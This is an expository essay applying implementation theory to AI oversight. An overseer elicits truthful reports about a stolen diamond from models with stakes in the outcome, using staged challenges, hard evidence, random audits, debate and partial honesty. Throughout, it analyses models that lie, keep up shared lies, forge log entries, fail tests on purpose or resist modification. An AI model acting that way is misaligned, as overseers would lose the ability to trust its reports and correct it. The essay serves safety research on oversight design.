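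If model 2 thinks there is even a tiny chance that the diamond is safe, this argument fails. Model 1 might be choosing Bottom only when the diamond is safe, and in that case Left would get model 2 a postponement instead of a rejection. Left is no longer dominated, so the wrong equilibrium returns.

With at least three agents and common knowledge, a designer can implement nearly any rule in undominated Nash equilibrium. Chung and Ely show that the designer can implement only monotonic rules if they also want good outcomes when information is almost complete. Their theorem assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. Payments can easily violate this assumption, since a case B model is indifferent between "reject" and "keep, minus 1" only when the diamond is safe. The 2012 theorem does not have this condition.

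### Fragile where the model gains from the theft

Some departures from common knowledge do damage only in proportion to their size. *Robust Implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2003) describes two agents with identical interests who each know half of the state. If the designer just asks them for what they know, there is one equilibrium in which both tell the truth and another in which both misreport. The designer can fix this by having agent 1 also say whether agent 2's report is "truth" or "lie", because both equilibria then give the right outcome. If the agents misjudge with probability ε which of the two equilibria they are in, the outcome can be wrong, but only with probability ε.

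Monotonic rules can also be robust in this way. According to Aghion and colleagues, in settings with payments, a designer can implement any monotonic rule with one target per state so that all equilibria stay close to the target when there are small errors. A model in case A shows why this is plausible. Suppose it thinks the diamond is stolen with probability *r* and can choose "keep" or "reject, plus 2". Keeping the plan is worth 3 − 2*r* to it, so it chooses "reject, plus 2" when *r* is above ½. A model that is 95% sure the diamond is stolen therefore makes the same choice as one that is certain.

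The overseer still has to pick the right kind of mechanism, and for case A models one without stages is safer. In Moore and Repullo's general design for two agents, each agent announces its own preferences and the other can challenge the announcement. Aghion and colleagues prove that truth-telling by both agents is never robust under this design, whatever the rule. The second agent agrees with an announcement it believes to be honest, even when its own signal contradicts it.

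The overseer needed stages only for Case B models, and no staged mechanism for them is robust in the theorem's sense. So elicitation is fragile when models gain from the event that the overseer fears, which is when the overseer most needs it to work. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) calls the theorem the period's main negative result in implementation theory.

Virtual implementation gives the overseer another option for case B. The altered rule, with its 1% of deliberate mistakes, is monotonic. When everyone reports "safe", a case B model gains 0.01 × (2*r* − 1) by challenging, so it should challenge whenever it thinks a theft is more likely than not. The mechanism therefore still works when the models are unsure, but the gain is at most 0.01. Aghion and colleagues report Matthew Jackson's warning that virtual implementation can fail if agents' preferences over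 lotteries are even slightly nonlinear.

The theorem also allows agents to be wrong about their own preferences, which some economists think is too pessimistic. The Bank of England working paper *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016) argues that each player typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors consistent with that. Chung and Ely likewise find that robustness is much less of a concern in their setting if agents are certain of their own preferences.

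This defence is weaker in the vault example. How much a case B model values the plan depends on the diamond, so a model that is unsure about the diamond is unsure about its own preferences. With two case B models, both models' preferences depend on the same diamond, and they can't each be better informed than the other. The overseer could use a case B model that knows the vault best as model 1 and a model that cares only about reward as its challenger. That should prevent the equilibrium in which model 1 abandons its own signal, but not the occasional lies, which occurred in the first example even though the buyer had the better signal.

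### Reporting before hearing the other model

The challenger backs down because it hears the announcement before it has to commit. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) proposes two-stage mechanisms called Simultaneous Report mechanisms. Under common knowledge, these fully implement any social choice function, and they assume little about how the agents reason. The solution concept, initial rationalizability, requires agents to begin by believing that the others are rational, that the others believe this too, and so on, but an agent that sees something it had ruled out may then believe anything.

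In a simplified mechanism for the vault, two case B models simultaneously report "safe" or "stolen", so neither sees the other's report. If they agree, the overseer acts on the report. If they differ, model 1 pays the fine of 10 and takes the same test as before, and model 2 gains 10 if the test supports its own report and loses 10 otherwise.

Model 2's payoffs are the same as in the original staged mechanism, except that a contrary report replaces the challenge. Whatever model 1 reports, model 2 does better by at least 7 if it tells the truth. Model 1 expects model 2 to report truthfully and has to match that report to avoid the fine. With the same error rates as before and thefts in 1 case in 10, both models now report what they saw, whereas in the staged version model 1 lied about 10% of thefts. The overseer still makes the wrong decision when the signals differ, in about 1% of cases.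 If thefts happen in only 1 case in 100, model 2 again does better to report "safe" whatever it saw, because a sign of theft is about as likely to be false as real.

Chen and colleagues prove that their own mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information. Their result can't extend to every small error that the 2012 theorem covers, because that theorem applies to any finite mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium. The simplified mechanism fails under some of these errors. If a disagreement means that the diamond is almost certainly safe, both models can report "safe" every time, with model 1 ready to pick "reject" if model 2 ever reports "stolen".

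Their experiments with people are still encouraging. The mechanism induced truth-telling well both with and without complete information, and did better than several rival mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency. Participants were also willing to use it when given the choice, unlike most pairs in the earlier experiments with three-stage mechanisms.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

An overseer would need to know more than each model's accuracy to tell which of these results applies to a group of language models. Two models that are each right 99% of the time disagree in about 2% of cases if their errors are independent, and never if they make exactly the same mistakes. The perturbation theorems concern disagreements, and especially which model is right when they occur. If model 1 is nearly always right when the two disagree, the challenger backs down, as in the first example from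 2012. If the model that reports "safe" is nearly always the right one, the second example applies, and the lie can become permanent.

High agreement between the models makes the theorems easier to apply, but it may be bad for the overseer. Models that share all their errors come close to common knowledge of what they all believe, so a mechanism could work perfectly and still elicit a false belief. Two models fooled by the same trick would both honestly report "safe", and neither would have any reason to challenge the other.

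**Calibration** means that when a model is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. This is usually desirable, but in the staged mechanism a well-calibrated model 2 defers to a better-informed liar. A stubborn model 2 that always trusted its own signal would challenge nearly every lie, and also about 1% of honest "safe" announcements. With fines of 10, model 1 would then do best to tell the truth. Having the models report simultaneously gives a similar result without requiring model 2 to be overconfident, provided thefts are not too rare.

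The overseer can measure all of this only on questions whose answers it can check. Two models might make independent mistakes about ordinary burglaries, which leave different traces in different sensors, but still make the same mistake about a theft designed to fool every sensor.

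## Evidence the overseer can check, and debate

In every mechanism so far, a model could send the same messages whether the diamond was safe or stolen, so only its preferences could make it behave differently. Keeping the plan is worth 2 to Case C models either way, so no design worked on them. They are much less of a problem if one of them can show the overseer evidence that exists only after a theft.

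Suppose that lifting the diamond leaves one odd entry in a pressure sensor's log. The overseer would never find it among millions of entries, but can recognise it once a model points to it. The overseer announces that it will keep the plan unless the model shows such an entry, in which case it will reject the plan and give the model a reward of 3. After a theft, the model gets 3 by showing the entry and 2 by staying quiet, so it shows the entry. If the diamond is safe, the model has the same preferences but no such entry to show, so the overseer keeps the plan.

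Kartik and Tercieux call evidence hard if an agent can produce it freely in some states and, in the others, no outcome could make producing it worthwhile. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) treats a piece of evidence as proof that the true state is one of those in which the agent could have presented it. Often only one answer to a question can be proved this way. In an example the paper borrows, a pianist can prove her skill by playing, but someone who can't play can't prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises. Similarly, no log entry can prove that the diamond is safe, because none proves that nobody tampered with anything. But the overseer doesn't need proof of both states, because if a model has good reason to show an entry that proves tampering and doesn't show one, the overseer can conclude that the diamond is safe.

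Ben-Porath and Lipman's condition, **measurability**, requires that whenever the target outcome differs between two states, the evidence available to at least one agent differs too. If preferences don't vary with the state, no mechanism can implement the target without measurability, because the agents would otherwise play the same game in two states with different target outcomes.

A model also needs a reason to show its evidence. Kartik and Tercieux find that a designer who relies on hard evidence needs some ability to reward agents. If the overseer could only choose "keep" or "reject", "keep" would already be a case C model's favourite outcome, so the model would never mention the log entry.

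### Evidence monotonicity

Kartik and Tercieux combine preferences and evidence in a single condition. Take a plan that assigns to each model *i* and each state *s* a piece of evidence *eᵢ*(*s*) that is free for the model to show in that state. (Showing nothing counts as evidence too.) The target rule is **evidence monotonic** if there is such a plan for which, whenever *f*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*′), some model *i*, outcome *x* and evidence *e*′ satisfy

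*uᵢ*(*f*(*s*), *s*) − *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*s*), *s*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*) − *cᵢ*(*e*′, *s*)

*uᵢ*(*x*, *s*′) − *cᵢ*(*e*′, *s*′) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*), *s*′) − *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*s*), *s*′)

This condition is Maskin monotonicity with evidence attached to each outcome. Instead of comparing outcomes alone, the model now compares each outcome together with the evidence the model shows with it.

Under the plan for the vault, a model shows nothing if the diamond is safe and shows the log entry if it is stolen. The offer "reject, plus 3, for the entry" rules out a false "safe", because a model can't accept it when the diamond is there and prefers it to keeping the plan when the diamond is gone. Requiring the same entry rules out a false "stolen" even more easily, because the entry doesn't exist when the diamond is safe.

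The condition is necessary for the same reason as Maskin's. If no model satisfies the two inequalities for *s* and *s*′, an equilibrium that gives the target outcome in *s* is still an equilibrium in *s*′. With three or more agents, the condition is also sufficient if, for any outcome in any state, at least two agents would prefer something else. Scarce rewards guarantee this requirement. For hard evidence, the no-veto-power condition is enough in its place. The mechanism uses Maskin's three rules, with evidence attached to every message.

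Kartik and Tercieux require that the evidence models show in equilibrium take no effort to produce. Suppose finding the log entry takes effort worth 1 to the model, and forging one takes effort worth 4. Offering "Reject, plus 4, for the entry" still breaks a false "safe", since the offer is worth 3 after a theft and 0 otherwise, compared with 2 for keeping the plan. But truthful reports of theft now have to come without the entry, because finding it takes effort, and so nothing breaks a false report of theft. Kartik and Tercieux show that the same problem prevents an employer from hiring the ablest worker at a wage equal to that worker's ability when the employer can observe only education, which takes less effort for able workers but some effort for everyone.

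An overseer probably shouldn't limit itself to evidence that the model can provide without effort. It can require the entry with every report of theft and reward the model enough to make up for the work of providing it. Kartik and Tercieux acknowledge that a designer who accepts evidence that takes effort to provide can generally achieve more.

### Proof on demand

The overseer in the opening example pays 3 for every theft. Ben-Porath and Lipman avoid this expense with a second agent, in a mechanism adapted from Moore and Repullo's. For two case C models, of which only model 1 can show the log entry, it could run as follows:

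1. Model 1 claims "safe" or "stolen", and model 2 agrees or challenges. The overseer acts on the claim either way.
2. If model 2 challenges, model 1 loses 3 and may show the entry. If it doesn't, it loses another 0.1.
3. Model 2 gains 3 if the result contradicts the claim, meaning an entry after "safe" or no entry after "stolen". Otherwise it loses 3.

Once challenged, model 1 shows the entry if it has one, because doing so saves 0.1 and changes nothing else.

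| Diamond | Model 1 claims | Entry shown if challenged? | Model 2 gets by challenging | Model 2 gets by agreeing | Model 1 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" | no | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | "stolen" | no | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 − 3.1 = −3.1 |
| Stolen | "safe" | yes | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Stolen | "stolen" | yes | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 does best by telling the truth in both states, even though it prefers that the plan be kept and holds the only proof against it. In equilibrium, model 2 never challenges, so nobody shows evidence or pays anything.

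The overseer needs to know nothing about the models' preferences except an upper limit on their stakes. With fines of 4, the same mechanism works for case A, B and C models, so the overseer doesn't have to find out which kind it has. This is a large gain, because without evidence no mechanism could distinguish case A from case B.

Under this mechanism, the overseer keeps the plan after a successful challenge, even though it now knows that the plan lost the diamond. It could instead reject the plan if model 1 shows the entry and keep it otherwise. Model 1 would then lose a plan worth 2 by showing the entry, so the charge for not showing it would have to rise from 0.1 to more than 2.

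Uncertainty is less of a problem here than in the staged mechanism for case B, where a challenge could convince model 1 that the diamond was safe after all and so change its choice in the last stage. Here that choice depends only on whether model 1 has the entry. But model 2 may still back down if it thinks model 1 is better informed.

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, do without stages. In their mechanism, two or more agents simultaneously claim a state and submit evidence, and measurability is enough to make every equilibrium truthful, including equilibria in which agents randomise. It works by removing different kinds of lies in turn. Suppose again that only model 1 can have the log entry, and that the diamond is gone:

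- Model 2 won't claim "safe", because model 1 could refute the claim with the entry and collect a large payment from it.
- Model 1 could claim "safe" and hold the entry back, since nobody else can refute it. But model 2's claim of "stolen" then lacks the evidence that should accompany it. Whenever that happens, each model pays a small charge that falls as it proves more, so model 1 shows the entry.
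- The two claims now imply different things about what evidence model 1 has. Model 1 pays a fine for the mismatch, which it can avoid by switching to "stolen".

If the diamond is safe, nobody can refute a false claim that it was stolen. But nobody can produce the entry to support that claim either, and a model is fined for an unsupported claim.

Banerjee and colleagues also show that the fines can be as small as the designer likes if there are at least three agents and the designer uses some randomisation. They still assume that the agents know what evidence exists in each state. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) relaxes this assumption and obtains full implementation in a finite mechanism when agents are unsure what evidence the others can show. Models that searched different parts of the same logs would probably be unsure in this way.

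### Forged records and hidden abilities

A language model can write a false log entry about as easily as it can copy a real one. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that their results still hold when evidence can be forged at any positive cost, however small, as long as the incentive to show the evidence is smaller still. In the mechanism above, the entry saves model 1 only 0.1, so it won't forge one if forging costs more than that. The opening example is much more vulnerable to forgery, because the overseer has to pay 3 to outweigh the model's interest in the plan, and a model that didn't care about the plan would forge an entry at any cost below 3.

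If a model can forge evidence freely, the same evidence is available in both states and measurability fails. The overseer should therefore look for evidence that a model can find but cannot write, such as sensor readings that the hardware signs cryptographically and stores where the models have no access. The plan also controls the vault's actuators, so it could erase an entry in these records or plant a false one. An overseer who rejects every plan that leaves an entry also favours thefts that leave none.

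Bergemann and colleagues build a similar asymmetry into their model of abilities. An AI agent's type consists of what it wants, what it can do and what it can find out. They define a **verification order** on these types, in which type *t* ranks at least as high as type *t*′ if *t* can pass every test that *t*′ can pass. An agent can then pretend to be any type ranked no higher than its own. For example, a model that can detect tampering can hide this by failing a detection test on purpose, but a model that can't detect tampering cannot pass the test.

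The value of such tests to the designer depends on which models are biased. In one of their examples, the designer tests a model before deciding which actions to permit. If more capable models are less biased, the designer does as well as if it already knew the model's abilities and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the designer gains nothing from testing and can do no better than to give every model the same permissions.

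Passing a test also proves less than the log entry does, because a model can show that it is able to detect thefts without showing that this diamond is gone. Bergemann and colleagues examine only whether honesty and obedience form *an* equilibrium of these mechanisms. They leave full implementation for future work, including mechanisms that could deter collusion. This part of their theory therefore does not rule out a second equilibrium in which two capable models both fail the detection test.

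### Opening the vault at random

Sometimes the overseer can produce the evidence itself with an audit, by opening the vault and rewarding the model according to what is inside.

Let a model report a probability *r* that the diamond is stolen. When an audit reveals the truth, write *y* = 1 for stolen and *y* = 0 for safe, and give the report the score

*S* = 1 − (*y* − *r*)²

If the model believes that the probability of theft is *q*, its expected score is

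1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

This is highest when *r* = *q*, so the model does best to report what it believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If an audit happens only with probability *e*, the overseer can give a reward of *S*/*e* after an audit and nothing otherwise, which keeps the expected reward at *e* × *S*/*e* = *S*. A single model that maximizes only its expected reward then has one best report, so there is no second equilibrium.

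If the model also has a stake in the plan, the overseer has to multiply the score by some number *K*. Suppose the overseer keeps the plan whenever *r* is below ½. A case C model that is certain of a theft can save the plan by reporting just under ½. This lowers its expected score by *K*/4 and gains it 2, so *K* must be greater than 8. The payment after an audit can then be as high as *K*/*e*, which is more than 800 if audits happen once in 100 cases and more than 8 million if they happen once in a million. An upper limit on rewards therefore sets a minimum frequency for audits. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) traces research on the related problem of costly verification back to Robert Townsend in 1979, and lists a 2017 paper by Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk on later checks with limited penalties.

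The calculation uses expected rewards, but training reinforces behavior only through rewards that are actually given. At one audit per million cases, a training run of 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no audit. In that case, training could not reinforce the behavior that audits are meant to reward, though a model that reasoned about expected rewards might still respond to the threat of an audit.

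Audits must also be as likely to succeed after a theft as before one. Suppose the overseer gets a conclusive result for 1 in 100 safe diamonds but only 1 in 1,000 stolen ones, and pays by the same rule in both cases. A model that is 90% sure of a theft then maximises its expected reward by reporting

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 47%

and the overseer keeps the plan. An audit that a good fake can fool is worse still. The scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting what the auditor will conclude, and a human simulator does that perfectly.

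If the overseer can open the vault whenever it wants but this is expensive, adding a second model removes almost all the cost of audits. Two case C models report simultaneously. If they agree, the overseer acts on the report and leaves the vault shut. If they disagree, it opens the vault, makes the right decision, pays 3 to the model that was right and fines the other 3. After a theft, a model that tells the truth gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by lying if the other model lies, and 0 instead of −3 if the other model is honest. If the diamond is safe, the figures are 5 instead of 0 and 2 instead of −1. Telling the truth is therefore strictly better whatever the other model does, and the vault stays shut unless one of them makes a mistake.

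So an overseer with frequent enough audits and large enough rewards needs only one model. It needs more than one if audits are too expensive to run at random, if rewards are capped too low, or if no audit will ever reveal the fact.

### Debate as a staged mechanism

Often the evidence exists but is too long to read. The case for "safe" might rest on a million log entries, of which a human judge has time to check one. Banerjee and colleagues assume for their main results that an agent can present all its evidence at once, and limiting how much it can present can restrict how the overseer can respond. Suppose only one model has evidence. It can prove that the diamond is gone, if it is, and that someone altered the camera, if someone did, but the judge has time to check only one proof. By Kartik and Tercieux's condition, the overseer then can't reserve a response for the case in which both are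 true, because the model could give the same proof if only the fact it proves were true. A second model could supply the other proof.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements in defense of opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The models compete over which small part of a long argument the judge should look at. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The pixels were hard evidence because the debaters couldn't change them.

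Debate can handle longer arguments by dividing them into smaller claims. In the vault example, model 1 claims that the diamond is safe and gives ten subclaims that together imply it. Model 2 disputes one of them, model 1 breaks that one into ten more, and they repeat the process. After six rounds they have narrowed a possible million steps to one, which the judge checks. We can solve this game backwards, like any staged mechanism. If the diamond is gone, at least one subclaim must be false at every level, so model 2 wins if it can always find a false one. If the diamond is safe and model 1's argument is sound, every challenge fails.

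In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium. So if the honest debater can guarantee a win, there is no equilibrium in which the lie wins. Rewarding two models for agreeing lacked this property. The property holds only if the models care about nothing except winning. Two case C debaters would both like "safe" to win after a theft, so the reward for winning has to outweigh the plan. In its agenda, the AI Security Institute raises the related question of how a debate changes if a model knows that it is in training and wants to avoid being modified. Such a model may have reasons to lose.

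The judge's final check is essential. If the judge instead picks the argument that sounds better, and which one sounds better doesn't depend on where the diamond is, then models that care only about reward play the same game in both states.

AISI also asks under what assumptions debate fails. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one kind of failure in 2020, the **obfuscated arguments problem**. A dishonest model gives an argument with many steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Model 2 may know that the diamond is gone and that the argument must therefore contain a mistake, but it can't locate the mistake, so it has no evidence to show the overseer. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, challenging a step at random misses the mistake 99.9% of the time.

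The arithmetic of audits may offer a way round this, because a random check that exposes the lie once in 1,000 cases is an audit with *e* = 1/1,000. Suppose model 2 cares only about reward, losing 1 for a failed challenge and gaining 2,000 for a successful one, and the overseer rejects the plan whenever model 2 challenges. If the argument contains a mistake, the expected reward for challenging is 2,000/1,000 − 0.999, or about 1. If it doesn't, the reward is −1. Model 2's decision therefore reveals whether there is a mistake, even though the check itself usually finds nothing.

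But the judge has to be extremely reliable. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound step more than about once in 2,000 checks, model 2 gains by challenging everything, and the overseer rejects every plan. Longer arguments require an even lower error rate.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover can then dispute these estimates, and the debate continues from there. Under the right assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

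The main assumption is stability: small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. An argument for "safe" that needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true is not stable, because lowering each step's probability from 1 to 0.999 lowers the conclusion's probability from 1 to about 0.37. An argument from a dozen sensors, any ten of which would be enough, is far more stable. An honest model could therefore lose the debate if its only argument for a true claim is unstable.

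Human and model judges have made far more than one error in 2,000 judgments. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had some hard evidence. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate. These figures are for whole answers, and a judge who only has to check a single step might do better. Stronger debaters could raise or lower these figures, since they would be better at both exposing and hiding mistakes.

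### Facts that no judge can check

The final check in a debate is useful only if its result depends on the fact in dispute. In the worst case that *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers, a diamond is stolen by means that no human understands, and every sensor reading is the same as if the diamond were safe. The models may know about the theft, but they have no reading to point to that would reveal it. Unless the overseer can read the predictor's internal computation, the final check will have the same result whether or not the diamond was stolen.

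Sometimes a model knows something but can't give reasoning that a judge could check, even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, it might have learned from thousands of earlier plans that plans like the one under review tend to end badly, without being able to name a feature that makes this one dangerous. It could report only its conclusion and a probability. If the overseer will eventually find out what happened, a scoring rule can reward the model according to how accurate that probability was.

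The overseer can never check some other facts against an outcome. If it rejects a plan because of a warning, it can't observe what the plan would have done, so it never learns whether the warning was right. It can score forecasts of small failures afterwards, but it can't score a forecast of a disaster that would leave nobody to score it.

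## Models with a slight preference for honesty

Suppose a theft leaves no evidence that the overseer could ever check, and the models rank every outcome the same way whether or not the diamond is there. The models can still face different incentives in the two states if they have even a slight preference against making false reports.

*Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) defines a very weak form of this preference. Given the other agents' messages, a **partially honest** agent strictly prefers a true message to a false one if the true message leads to an outcome at least as good for the agent. If the false message leads to an even slightly better outcome, the agent lies, so honesty only breaks ties. Other economists subtract a small amount from the agent's payoff whenever it lies, which has nearly the same effect. The examples below subtract 0.01.

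A slight preference for honesty is enough to create the preference reversal that case C models lacked. If the plan will be kept either way, a partially honest model would rather say "stolen" after a theft and "safe" if the diamond is still there. Kartik and Tercieux treat a false report as evidence that an agent slightly dislikes producing, and find that every target rule is then evidence monotonic. But the preference only breaks ties, so a mechanism still has to create them, and the obvious mechanisms don't.

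### Paying for agreement, and voting

In the agreement game, each of two models earns 1 if their reports match. If the diamond is gone and model 2 says "safe", model 1 gets 0.99 by repeating the lie (1 for matching, minus 0.01 for lying) and 0 by telling the truth. Model 1 would tell the truth in this case only if its preference for honesty were worth more than 1.

A majority vote with the same pay for every model does better at first. Suppose three partially honest models have no stake in the plan, and all falsely report "safe". Any one of them can switch to "stolen" without changing the decision or its pay, so it switches. The others have nothing to lose by telling the truth either, and the only equilibrium is three true reports. (With no stakes and flat pay, the overseer could have asked just one of them.)

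Now let each model gain 2 if the overseer keeps the plan. After a theft, a model's best report depends on the other two:

| The other two report | Payoff from "safe" | Payoff from "stolen" | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| both "safe" | 1.99 (keep) | 2 (keep) | "stolen" |
| one of each | 1.99 (keep) | 0 (reject) | "safe" |
| both "stolen" | −0.01 (reject) | 0 (reject) | "stolen" |

Unanimous lying is still not an equilibrium, but there is now an equilibrium in which two models lie, one tells the truth, and the overseer keeps the plan by two votes to one. The truth-teller is honest because its vote doesn't affect the outcome, and each liar keeps lying because switching its vote would change it.

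If the diamond were safe, all three models would report "safe", since that report is true and never hurts them. A single report of "stolen" therefore reveals the theft. But a model will dissent from a unanimous lie only if the overseer ignores the dissent, which leaves the model's payoff unchanged. If the overseer instead rejects the plan whenever any model reports "stolen", dissenting lowers the model's payoff by 2, and no model will do it.

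### How one honest model breaks a unanimous lie

Dutta and Sen's mechanism also ignores a lone dissenter, but it gives the remaining liars a reason to fall out. Each model sends the same three-part message as in Maskin's mechanism (a state, an outcome and a whole number), but the overseer has only two rules:

1. If all the models, or all but one, name the same state together with its target outcome, the overseer carries out that outcome.
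2. In every other case, the model with the highest number gets the outcome it named.

Suppose there are three case C models, and keeping the plan is worth 2 to each of them in either state. As in the earlier version of Maskin's mechanism, the overseer can give up to 5 units of reward, but only to one model at a time. The diamond is gone, and all three models report "safe, keep". No model can change the outcome alone, so models that cared only about outcomes would have no reason to change their reports. But if model 1 is partially honest, it prefers to switch to "stolen", because the plan is kept either way. The unanimous lie is therefore not an equilibrium.

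The overseer still keeps the plan, because two of the three reports agree. But each of the two liars can now break the agreement by changing its message. Model 2 could name "keep, plus 5 for me" and a high number, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 7. Model 3 could do the same. The two lies would be stable only if both liars already had their favourite outcome, which is impossible when rewards are scarce. Three reports of "stolen, reject" are stable, because no single model can change the outcome and none is lying.

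The honest model doesn't have to persuade the others or give up anything it wants. When it leaves the majority, the other two votes become decisive, which gives each liar a selfish reason to break from the shared lie.

Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more agents, at least one of them partially honest, a designer can fully implement any rule that satisfies the no-veto-power condition, even if the rule is not monotonic. This would be a large gain over the mechanisms that relied on stakes, because the overseer would not have to know whether the models gain or lose by the theft, or which of them is honest. Dutta and Sen define a state as a set of preferences over outcomes, but the step that removes the lie uses only the fact that the report is false, so it works for case C too.

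They also find that the theorem holds if there is any positive probability that a model is partially honest. Suppose the other models know only that model 1 is partially honest with probability 1%, and all of them are reporting "safe" after a theft. An honest version of model 1 would switch to "stolen". Model 2 can then name a high number and its favourite outcome at no risk. In 99 cases out of 100 it is the only dissenter and the overseer ignores it. In the remaining case model 1 dissents too, which starts the contest, and model 2 wins. Model 2's expected gain is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so it stops reporting "safe". The gain shrinks in proportion to the probability that model 1 is honest.

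The number contest is the weak point, and it has the same faults here as in Maskin's mechanism. If all the agents are partially honest, Dutta and Sen can replace it with a simpler mechanism in which telling the truth is best whatever the others do. But the designer must be able to make some agents indifferent to an outcome without affecting the rest. A decision to keep or reject the plan affects every model with a stake in it, so the simpler mechanism suits only models that don't care about the decision.

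### A witness whose report decides nothing

Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, remove the contest and need only two agents. One agent's report settles the decision. The other agent is a witness whose report affects only the first agent's pay. In the vault, the overseer does whatever model 1's report implies, and fines model 1 by 3 if model 2's report differs. With two case C models, of which model 2 is partially honest, the payoffs after a theft are as follows (model 1's first):

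| | Model 2: "stolen" | Model 2: "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1: "stolen"** | reject: 0, 0 | reject: −3, −0.01 |
| **Model 1: "safe"** | keep: −1, 2 | keep: 2, 1.99 |

Whichever row model 1 picks, model 2 gets 0.01 more by telling the truth. Model 1 can work this out, so it expects 0 from telling the truth and −1 from lying, and it tells the truth too. The fine only has to exceed model 1's stake of 2. Because the argument takes two steps and every comparison is strict, the mechanism still works when there are small doubts about the state, unlike the staged mechanisms for case B. Kartik and colleagues point out that Dutta and Sen had conjectured that no simple mechanism of this kind would work for two agents.

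In return, the overseer has to know that model 2 is honest, unless both models are. The mechanism also relies on model 2 taking model 1's report as given. Both models would be better off in the bottom right corner. If the overseer trains them together over thousands of cases, and model 2 always says "safe", model 1 will learn to say it too. Model 2 would then be choosing between rewards of about 2 and 0, which is no longer a tie. The overseer could avoid this by using a witness it no longer trains, so that rewards for helping to save the plan never shape the witness's reports.

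### Reports in small steps

A model that has some preference for honesty may still tell pointless lies. Two earlier results by Hitoshi Matsushima rule out such lies by assumption. *Behavioral Aspects of Implementation Theory* (Matsushima 2007) assumes that every agent dislikes telling white lies, which are lies that bring it no material benefit. *Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima 2008) makes a similar assumption in a setting where the fines are small and, according to Dutta and Sen, the agents may hold different information about the state.

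*Implementation, Honesty, and Common Knowledge* (Matsushima, 2020) drops this assumption. An honest agent may tell white lies, and slightly dislikes lying only when the lie increases its payoff. The design builds on Matsushima and Noda's payment rule. Both work even if no participating agent is honest, as long as it is not common knowledge that the agents are all selfish. Matsushima and Noda's two-agent example shows what gives agents an incentive to tell the truth.

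Each model reports a probability *m* that the diamond is stolen and receives a reward of −(*m*₁ − *m*₂)², which still depends only on agreement. Suppose the diamond is gone, and an honest model's utility also includes a dishonesty penalty of λ(1 − *m*). If it expects the other model to report some *m*, it can report *m* + δ instead, which lowers its reward by δ² and its dishonesty penalty by λδ. For a small enough δ the drop in the penalty is larger, and the best choice is δ = λ/2. In the original agreement game a model had to give up the whole reward to tell the truth, but here it can become slightly more truthful while losing very little reward.

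A selfish model, which cares only about reward, reports the average of what it expects the other model to report. If it thinks there is even a small chance that the other model is honest, that average is slightly higher than what selfish models would report. So the selfish model raises its report, the honest model responds with a slightly higher one, and the only equilibrium is *m* = 1.

The steps can be very small. With λ = 0.02 and a 1% chance that the other model is honest, a selfish model moves up by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 with each step. Getting from a confident "safe" to a confident "stolen" takes about 10,000 steps, and each one improves the selfish model's reward by a hundred-millionth of a unit. Ideal reasoners would go straight to a confident "stolen", but a noisy training process would almost certainly not respond to gains this small.

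Other tendencies can affect reports in the same way. If some models had a habit of saying "safe" that was as common and strong as the preference for honesty, it would cancel the effect of honesty after a theft, and a stronger habit would move the reports towards the lie. Matsushima and Noda accept that reports end up near the truth only if honesty outweighs such motives. They also warn that an agent who believes the others are like itself is more likely to take everyone's selfishness as common knowledge, in which case any shared lie is stable. They advise the planner to recruit agents with diverse backgrounds, and an overseer who uses several copies of one model does the opposite.

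Matsushima turns these reports into a decision by adding the many small rounds of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, with at least three agents and a fine for the first agent whose report in these rounds differs from its neighbour's opening report. Once the opening reports are true, the later reports are true as well.

### Honesty in people and in language models

The assumption of a slight preference for honesty has decent support in people. Matsushima (2021), in *Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, relies on a meta-analysis by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019). Across its 90 studies, more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries gave up a large fraction of what they could have gained by lying.

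The wording of a mechanism's messages also matters. In the experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), participants could settle on the designer's target or on an outcome that suited the workers better. Explicitly calling a misreport a lie moved them towards truthful reports. An overseer could easily do the same by having models state that the diamond is gone instead of choosing option B.

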